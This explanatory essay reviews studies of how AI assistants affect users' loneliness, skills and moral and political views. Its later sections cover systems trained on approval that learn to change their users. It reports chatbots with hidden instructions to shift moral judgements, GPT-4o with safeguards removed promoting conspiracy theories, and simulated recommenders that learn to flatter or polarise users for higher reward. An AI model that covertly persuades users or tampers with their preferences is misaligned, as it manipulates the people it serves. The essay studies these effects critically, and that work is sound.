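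The comparison group gave up AI for a day because people who know they are in the untreated group may drop out or answer differently. Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection.

Loneliness fell slightly further in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (β = −0.10). The fourteen-day group also felt better supported (β = 0.10) and met people in person more often (β = 0.18). They interacted with more people each day, and this gap widened over the fortnight. They worked for about as long as the one-day group, and their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change.

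Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical help from an assistant replaces small exchanges with other people. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. If Ruth can't ask the assistant how to word a budget line, she may ring the charity's treasurer, who might also ask how she is. But only about 8% of the fourteen-day group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and 42% described little or no change in social life. In a separate analysis, seeing more of other people and enjoying it more statistically accounted for part of the fall in loneliness. However, the researchers had not assigned anyone to be more sociable, so these changes may not have caused the fall.

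This explanation could also account for why the result differs from that of the sycophancy trial, in which people spent as much time with others as before. That trial added conversations about personal dilemmas, while this one removed an assistant that people consulted about everything. Ruth might discuss the quarrel with both the assistant and her sister, but once the assistant has given her a recipe, she has no reason to ask anyone else for one.

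Other explanations are possible. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or fourteen, and those giving it up for fourteen may have decided to make good use of the time. They could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. More of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey (86% against 74%), so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for dropouts, but no adjustment can account for every difference.

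Two weeks after the ban ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.16). This estimate is larger than the earlier one, but that doesn't mean the benefit grew, because it was calculated differently and covers the 442 people who answered the later survey. The fourteen-day group reported using AI less than the others, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was small enough to be due to chance. Some people may have kept asking others for help out of habit, much as households kept saving electricity after their energy reports stopped, but the survey did not measure such habits.

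People with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from stopping, but those who used it longer each day did not. Zhao and colleagues think assistants may become part of people's routines over time. Early adopters could also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose when to open their accounts.

A trial like this measures what happens when established users stop using AI. It doesn't show that AI made them lonely in the first place, or that they would stay less lonely if they quit permanently.

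### A year of companionship

Studies that follow people for longer usually have to give up random assignment. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, studied more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed participants four times over a year about their loneliness and their use of chatbots for company.

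When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not clearly predict feeling less connected. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier therefore rests on the single question alone.

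Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but the earlier change may not have caused the later one. After a break-up, for example, someone might turn to a chatbot in March and feel lonelier by June because friends have stopped checking on them. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a preregistered experiment in which a highly supportive chatbot did less to relieve loneliness than texting a randomly chosen person. Whether a chatbot helps probably depends on what it replaces. It might help someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, but be a poor substitute for texting a friend.

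### From the chat window to other people

Regular use may also change how people treat others. An assistant needs no greeting or thanks, and interrupting it isn't rude. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, classed the user's tone as blunt (terse commands with no softening words) in 81.5% of them, polite in 5.6%, and rude in 0.9%.

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that habits formed with an assistant, such as giving curt commands, carry over into dealings with people. They call this *norm leakage*. They reason that people who practise a behaviour in one setting are more likely to repeat it in settings that seem similar. A chat with an assistant looks much like a chat with a colleague. Someone who has spent an hour typing "shorter" and "again, less formal" might then message a colleague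 in the same style. The researchers suspect that sycophantic assistants make this worse by rewarding curt commands with eager compliance.

The clearest test is *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). In two experiments with 1,261 people, participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but the researchers introduced it to some people as an AI and to others as a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption they believed another person had written. Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated the caption lower (d = 0.24 in the first experiment).

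They had also been more demanding towards their partner, but not clearly less polite. If something carried over, it was more likely a demanding attitude than bad manners. Participants gave their ratings immediately afterwards, and Tey and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasted.

Other experiments also suggest that how people treat bots can affect how they treat other people. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), people who had blamed ChatGPT for poor work then wrote more negative emails to an imagined subordinate than people who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38 on the researchers' scale). The researchers had set the emotional tone of the first task, so this may reflect a lingering mood rather than a habit. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people played games with simple bots before playing with other people, and both cooperative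 and uncooperative behaviour carried over. If the same is true of AI assistants, people who are patient with them might be practising patience.

All of these effects appeared within one session, but habits form through repetition. People also learn to speak differently to different listeners, so the way they talk to an assistant may not carry over to other people. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* describes the effect on real-life behaviour as unclear, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large or lasting it is. A better test would randomly assign people to assistants that respond differently to curt commands and, after several months, compare the messages those people send to their colleagues.

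### Doctors working without their AI

Reliance can also affect how carefully people work alone. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

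The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and in 22.4% of the later ones. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be a change in diligence, a part of character, as well as in skill.

But the study compared two periods, and the use of AI was not the only difference between them. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients differed too, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if the early rates were unusually high. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations,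 a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months earlier. A loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain that figure, so busier days or different patients may have contributed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while using the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

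The two results could both be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some days while still using the AI on others, and may have searched on their unaided days the way they did with the AI. The Norwegian doctors no longer had the AI at all, so they had time to go back to searching for themselves. Pedersen and colleagues think any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. However, they counted polyps by size and did not confirm adenomas in the laboratory, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

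People who use an assistant most days will find the Polish arrangement more familiar, since the doctors there did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it. Ruth still writes some messages herself, but she uses an assistant for many others in the same week. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI for periods in random order. These trials should also record how long each doctor spends looking for adenomas, which the Polish data did not include. A doctor who looks for just as long but misses more adenomas has probably lost some skill, while one who spends less time looking may only have become less careful.

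## How conversations and writing suggestions shift moral and political views

Suppose Ruth's charity has promised to support one family for a year, and then she works out that the same money would buy school meals for forty children. If she asks an AI assistant what to do, it might tell her to keep the promise or to help as many people as she can. Either answer could settle this decision, but if its advice on her next twenty decisions follows the same reasoning, she may begin to reason that way herself.

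Researchers have tested whether chatbots can shift people's views by building some that argue for a particular moral or political position. These experiments show what chatbots can do when instructed to take a side. There is much less evidence about ordinary assistants, which usually aren't given such instructions.

### Separating two moral tendencies

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from *deontology*, which judges an act by whether it follows moral rules, such as not harming innocent people. The other argued from *utilitarianism*, which judges an act by how much it improves people's lives overall.

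Lyu and colleagues measured these tendencies with *process dissociation*, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. Someone who says they would harm one person to save several may care a great deal about saving lives, or may just not mind harming people. The method separates these two explanations by using two kinds of dilemma.

In ten conflicting dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so a concern for rules favours refusing and a concern for outcomes favours going ahead. In ten one-sided dilemmas, a similar act does too little good to justify it, so both concerns favour refusing. People who care about outcomes should therefore refuse more often in the one-sided dilemmas. If c is the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person refuses, and s is the share of one-sided dilemmas in which they refuse, the outcome-based tendency U and the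 rule-based tendency D are

U = s − c

D = c / (1 − U)

U measures how much the consequences change a person's answers, and D measures how often they refuse to do harm when consequences don't decide the matter. Suppose Ruth refuses in 6 of the 10 conflicting dilemmas and 9 of the 10 one-sided ones. Her U is 0.3 and her D is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A neighbour who refuses in 6 of the 10 dilemmas of each kind has a U of 0 and a D of 0.6. Ruth pays more attention to consequences and also objects more strongly to doing harm, but we would miss both differences if we counted only the conflicting dilemmas.

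### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot

In the first experiment, 124 people answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, which the researchers assigned at random, and then gave their own answer. Each discussion lasted about two and a half exchanges on average. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas alone again.

The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for the whole experiment and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

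| Tendency and chatbot | Before | Right after discussion | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based tendency, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based tendency, outcome-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based tendency, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based tendency, outcome-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency it argued for and did not clearly change the other. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in the rule-based tendency and 0.98 in the outcome-based tendency, which are large effects for one session. Two weeks later, more than half of each difference remained (0.53 and 0.73).

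Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the chatbots' arguments. Over the two weeks, the outcome-based tendency fell by 0.16 and the rule-based tendency by 0.23, and these falls are too close to show that one kind of influence lasts longer than the other. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless say that the outcome-based tendency held up better, on the grounds that its fall could have been due to chance while the rule-based fall probably was not.

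The main weakness is that participants answered the same 20 dilemmas all three times. If Ruth decided during the discussion that a particular act was wrong, she might remember her verdict and repeat it two weeks later, but still judge a new dilemma as she would have before the discussion. Rahman and colleagues found a shift in value priorities that had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, although their chatbots made no recommendations and may have had less influence to begin with.

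The first experiment also had no group without a chatbot, and 34 of the 160 people who signed up did not finish. Practice alone probably does not explain the results, since each tendency rose only in the group whose chatbot argued for it.

### From dilemmas to policies

A second experiment tested whether the influence extended to questions the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 274 people in the United States to the rule-based chatbot, the outcome-based chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for it.

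The rule-based chatbot again strengthened the rule-based tendency, by d = 0.77 compared with people who had no chatbot. This time it also weakened the outcome-based tendency, by 0.75. The outcome-based chatbot strengthened the outcome-based tendency by 0.67.

For the policies, the researchers calculated *indirect effects*, which estimate how much a treatment changes one thing by changing another. The rule-based chatbot raised people's rule-based score by 0.63 points, and each extra point went with about 0.83 points less support for a policy guaranteeing freedom of choice on abortion. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of −0.52 points. The effects were smaller but also negative for compulsory vaccination (−0.44), the use of torture on terrorists (−0.31) and a ban on most private gun ownership (−0.22). The death penalty was the only one of the 11 policies where the effect on agreement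 could easily be due to chance, though people still became less likely to vote for it. The outcome-based chatbot had no clear indirect effect on any policy.

Support fell for policies associated with both the left and the right, so people probably had not adopted a political position. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think mainly about rules see voting for a new policy as an act they could be blamed for, and see leaving the law alone as safer.

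This is better evidence of a changed standard than repeated answers to the same dilemmas. But the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots, not people's moral tendencies. Devoutly religious people might score high on the rule-based tendency and also oppose abortion because of their faith, in which case the calculation would overstate the chatbot's effect. The indirect effect also covers only one route by which the chatbot could change policy ratings. The same chatbot weakened people's concern for outcomes, which could have pushed their ratings the other way. Participants also rated the policies in the same session, so we don't know how they would have rated them two weeks later.

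### A chatbot with instructions to shift ratings

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

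After rating a scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the act and had secret instructions to change the rating. If the participant had given more than 5, it argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the pressure the person in the scene was under. If the participant had given less than 5, it emphasised harm and duty. For the other four scenes, the chatbot talked about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Participants rated each scene again straight afterwards, and 47 of them rated the scenes again about two weeks later.

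Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings of scenes the chatbot had not discussed stayed at about 5.5.

Teng and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Their main comparison covers 51 people and gives t = 3.514, where t is the average difference divided by its standard error. When researchers compare the same people under two conditions, they can calculate the effect size d by dividing t by the square root of the number of people. That gives 3.514/√51, or about 0.49, but the paper reports 0.181. For the comparison two weeks later, the same calculation gives 0.31, but the paper reports 0.413. The recalculated effect therefore shrinks over the two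 weeks instead of growing.

Other effect sizes in the paper are too high. For the stricter ratings, it reports d = 1.576 right after the chat and 2.269 two weeks later. Each d should be the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes, but these numbers match the standard deviations themselves. The correct division gives about 0.79 and 0.65. The effect is still sizeable, but nothing suggests that it was growing.

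Another problem is that the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which is how extreme ratings tend to move anyway, through *regression to the mean*. An unusually high rating may partly reflect a passing mood or a hasty reading, so the person's next rating tends to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the undiscussed scenes into those with high and low first ratings. Straight after the chat, ratings of the discussed scenes had shifted more than ratings of these matched scenes, so the chatbot probably did have an immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, high ratings of the undiscussed scenes fell without any persuasion, so some of the apparently lasting leniency may have appeared even without the chat. The clearest check would compare the first and last ratings of the matched scenes, but the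 paper compares only the first with the second and the second with the third.

Talking about cats is also a weak comparison, because five minutes of thinking about why the manager promoted his relative might soften Ruth's judgement even if nobody argued with her. No participant talked to a human persuader, either. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may outlast human influence, because an earlier study found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within three days. But that study measured something different, and the effect of a five-minute discussion with a thoughtful friend might last just as long.

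The paper's title refers to moral values, but participants rated eight scenes, and most participants barely changed how much punishment they thought people deserved. Ruth might call the manager's favouritism a 6 instead of a 7 because the chatbot mentioned something she hadn't considered, such as pressure from his family, and still care about fairness as much as before. To detect a change in that value, researchers would have to show her new cases of favouritism and see whether she had become more tolerant of them.

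Participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the other one and found it about as convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the persuasion. This evidence is only indirect, because someone can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

### Arguments against conspiracy theories

Chatbots told to change people's minds can also do good. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4, which argued against it. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that people hold such beliefs for emotional or social reasons and ignore evidence against them.

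*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up with 2,193 people, examined why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time. The researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other groups, the AI was told to inform people without persuading them, was told to keep its replies short, or sent only a single message. None of these changes made much difference. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without using facts or arguments.

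The evidence an AI supplies seems to matter more than people's trust in AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the conversations reduced these beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. In a separate experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, confidence in health conspiracies fell by 7 points out of 100 after a chat with an AI and rose by less than 1 point in a comparison group. About 12% of those who talked to the AI went from believing the theory to doubting it, compared with fewer than 1% of the comparison group.

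These conversations change beliefs about facts and can leave a person's values unchanged. Someone who thinks the government secretly sprays chemicals from aircraft may care about honesty and public health, and can still care about both after learning that the trails are condensation. The change also rests on reasons they can check for themselves, which is less clearly true when a chatbot has hidden instructions to make them stricter or more lenient.

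The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
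| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two versions were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at countering them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards hardly helped, but an instruction to be accurate reduced the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and left most of the beneficial effect intact. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories a little, perhaps because it could mislead people by carefully selecting true facts. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

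People could not easily tell which AI was misleading them. In the first of these experiments, the AI that promoted conspiracy theories got higher ratings for its arguments than the AI that argued against those theories, and people considered it no more biased. A developer who relied on those ratings would have preferred the misleading version.

Two results were encouraging. Large changes in belief were more often toward the truth. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for one. The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, belief fell to about 6 points below its level before the first.

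People's belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI had not mentioned, also moved a little in the same direction as their belief in the one they had discussed. This could mean that some people had become more or less suspicious in general, which would be closer to a change of disposition. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and they measured these beliefs right after the conversation.

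### Suggestions that appear while people write

Ruth can receive opinions without asking for them. If her email program suggests how to finish her sentences, she may read dozens of suggestions in a morning without thinking of them as advice.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an early test in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. They could accept a suggestion word by word or ignore it.

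The suggestions changed what people wrote, with an effect size of about d = 0.5. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it does good as people who wrote alone. Convenience explains some of this, because the effect was larger among those who finished quickly. But participants wrote most of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect was still d = 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes.

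When the researchers later asked participants their own opinion, the effect was only about 0.2. For instance, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The posts changed more than twice as much as the opinions did, so judging participants by their posts would have overestimated how far their minds had changed.

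Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models and 2,582 people, in two experiments described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some saw suggestions in favour of it, some first read a list of the same arguments, and some wrote without help. The suggestions moved people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

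Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. This group probably included many who disagreed with the assistant, since people who disagreed with it in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer of its suggestions. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to influence them.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. The views of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change.

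It isn't clear why writing has this effect, but Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations. People may change their opinion to match what they just wrote because the mismatch is uncomfortable, or they may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily when people take the survey. If so, the effect might fade once other arguments come to mind again, but the researchers measured only short-term effects, so they can't tell.

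### Do warnings help?

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, as senior researcher Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Most people who saw the biased suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them.

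Warnings have worked better in other studies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those who had read a warning were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. In one experiment, though, the warning didn't stop people from following bad suggestions while the AI was still helping them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT is less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they think it is politically biased.

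These results may differ because the tasks do. In a classification task, a person who expects mistakes can catch them by checking the item. An essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to check against, and a suggested sentence can be reasonable even if every suggestion favours the same side. If people are influenced by what they themselves write, distrusting the assistant may not protect them.

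In the conspiracy experiments, the correction answered each false claim with evidence, while the autocomplete users learned only that the assistant was biased. Ruth might therefore gain more from seeing the best opposing arguments than from a label saying "suggestions may be biased". Nobody has compared the two remedies in a writing tool.

### What an ordinary assistant does

In all the experiments above, someone had told the AI which side to take. A government, company or campaign could do the same, so the results are reasonable evidence of what a biased system might achieve. But they are a poor guide to what happens when Ruth asks a standard assistant about her charity's budget. Her assistant hasn't been told to make her a utilitarian, and it may argue for following rules in one conversation and for getting the best outcome in another. The sycophancy experiments suggest it is also likely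 to agree with whatever she already thinks.

An assistant's training, or principles its developers wrote for other purposes, can still make it lean consistently in one direction without anyone intending it. Lyu and colleagues point out that rules meant to govern a chatbot's own behaviour could also influence its users. To measure this, researchers would have to repeat the dilemma experiment with an assistant in its normal state.

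Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, used a chatbot with no instructions to persuade, but they studied how people see themselves rather than their moral opinions. They asked 92 people in the United States to rate themselves on 20 personality traits before and after chatting with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. Half discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular online. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the questionnaire 100 times and used its average answers as its personality.

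After personal conversations, people's ratings of themselves were slightly closer to the chatbot's (d = 0.22). The average difference per trait fell from 21 to 19 points on a scale from 0 to 100. After impersonal conversations, the change was small enough to be due to chance. People who had talked about personal matters also became slightly more similar to one another. Of this group, 72% said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

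The researchers think that people pick up a chatbot's personality from its language, much as friends come to see themselves as alike. A simpler explanation is that the chat put people in a good mood. If GPT-4o rated itself highly on pleasant traits, people who felt more cheerful afterwards would have rated themselves closer to it even if its personality hadn't influenced them. People whose ratings moved further towards the chatbot's also enjoyed the conversation more, which fits either explanation. Testing a gloomier chatbot would help separate the two explanations, because if mood were the cause, people who enjoyed the conversation would move away from the chatbot's ratings.

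The researchers describe the change as short-term and did not check whether it lasted. The change is also in how people describe themselves, which can differ from how they behave. After a warm conversation about her hopes for the charity, Ruth might rate her patience at 72 out of 100 when she would have said 70 that morning. Her sister would be a better judge of whether she had become more patient.

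## Why systems trained on approval can learn to change their users

Training can push an assistant to influence people even if nobody has told it to. Suppose a user named Ruth asks about a funding application, and the assistant's reply slightly changes what she hopes to hear next time. She rates the next reply, and the developer uses her rating, along with many others, to update the model. The ratings are supposed to show what users want, but some come from users whom earlier replies have already changed.

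Some of the changes this loop causes are side effects. An assistant that rewrites sentences well may leave Ruth less patient with her own drafts, but her impatience doesn't raise its ratings. Other changes lead to higher ratings later. If the training method counts those later ratings, it strengthens the behaviour that caused the change. This can happen without the assistant planning to change Ruth, because training makes replies more likely when more approval followed them.

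### Ten sessions with Ruth

Suppose Ruth approves of candid comments on her drafts with probability 0.7 and of flattering ones with probability 0.6. One flattering session changes her, so that she later approves of flattery with probability 0.9. Her approval of candour stays at 0.7. (All these numbers are invented.)

Over ten sessions, candour gets 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 approvals on average, and flattery gets 0.6 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.7. A *one-step* learner, whose training counts only the current session, stays candid because 0.7 is more than 0.6. A *long-horizon* learner, whose training counts the total over many sessions, flatters. Two sessions are enough for flattery to come out ahead, by 1.5 to 1.4, because it gets 0.1 fewer approvals than candour in the first session and 0.2 more in each later one.

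Whether flattery served Ruth better depends on which Ruth judges the ten sessions.

| Who judges | Ten candid sessions | Ten flattering sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth as she was at the start | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Ruth as she is during each session | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| Ruth as she is at the end | 7.0 | 9.0 |

Because her standards have changed, she would now rate the flattering assistant's feedback as excellent from the first day, even though it was worse by the standards she started with.

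### Which self should judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* normally assigns a fixed score to each outcome. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The system's actions can change θ, which can change the score that the same reply gets.

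They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Ruth's case is ambiguous because candour is best by her original standard and flattery is best by her later one. In the paper's example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's scores, each given at the time, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, even though at first he never wants to see such material.

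Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states of mind and no way back to the first. A system that maximizes the sum of a person's reactions as they happen will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it. Any reward lost in making the change is lost once, while the gain from the higher average keeps growing. In Ruth's case, the best average is 0.9 after the change and 0.7 without it.

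Letting the original Ruth judge everything can trap people in views they would have outgrown. The paper describes a hypothetical therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. We also can't tell from the numbers alone which self deserves more trust. If we replace the flattery in Ruth's example with hard questions that she finds annoying at first and later learns to value, every figure in the table stays the same, but most people would welcome the change in her.

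The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. One of the most cautious objectives allows a system to influence a person only if every self that person could become would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out converting Bob, but in some cases it also prevents the system from doing anything.

### Incentives that stay hidden

A system trained to maximise reward over many steps has an incentive to flatter Ruth. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training on one step at a time can fail to prevent this problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For a recommender system, which chooses what to show people, the inputs include the users and their interests.

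Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would improve the system's score, and *revealed* when the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and experience. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*. An incentive is *pursued* if the system actually behaves that way. In Ruth's example, the incentive to flatter is present for both learners but hidden from the one-step learner.

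The researchers tested this with a simple game that has the same structure. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by half a point now and raises it by a whole point in the next round. A learner trained only on its current reward should therefore not cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced that result. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often began to cooperate. Each one still trained only on its current reward, but copying the best scorers selected for behavior that brought a later benefit.

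The same selection had a similar effect in a simulated news recommender, where predictions became accurate sooner but users' interests also changed faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, because people who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Similarly, an assistant's approval could rise without any user changing if the people who dislike flattery leave.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. Their results matter for assistants because companies select among versions too. A developer might train on single replies but release whichever version people come back to most, which would bring long-term effects back into training and selection.

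### Simulated users and user tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as *learnable* if a system can change users' interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not change users' preferences.

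The second definition separates rewarded changes from side effects. If flattery could not change Ruth, her approval of it would stay at 0.6 and the long-horizon learner would be candid. This learner flatters only because flattery changes her, so it exploits user tampering. The one-step learner would be candid whether or not flattery could change her.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then built a simulation in which a program recommended 30 political articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. The researchers programmed the users so that articles from the opposing side made them more loyal to their own. They trained the program with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run reward of each action.

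The program learned a three-stage strategy. It first identified which side a user was on, then showed them mostly articles from the other side, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it switched to articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. It did not use this strategy on centrists, since its recommendations could not polarise them. It also used the strategy on simulated users who had not appeared in training.

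A much simpler program earned a similar total reward without tampering. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the time and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward in this simulation, yet training repeatedly led to it. A developer might be able to prevent tampering without losing much engagement. But the researchers had built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the simulation shows what a learner can do with such an effect, not how often real people respond that way.

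### Measuring and penalising the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method uses records of users' past choices to train a model of how their preferences develop, then uses that model to simulate how those preferences would change under the new recommender.

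The researchers judge the predicted changes by comparing them with *safe shifts*, which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. The simplest safe shift is no change at all. Another is the *natural preference shift*, which is how people's preferences would develop without the recommender's influence. The researchers approximate it with a recommender that chooses items at random.

The researchers tested a one-step and a long-horizon recommender, each with and without a penalty for unsafe shifts, on simulated users with known true preferences. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences. Higher scores are better, and scores can be negative.

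| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
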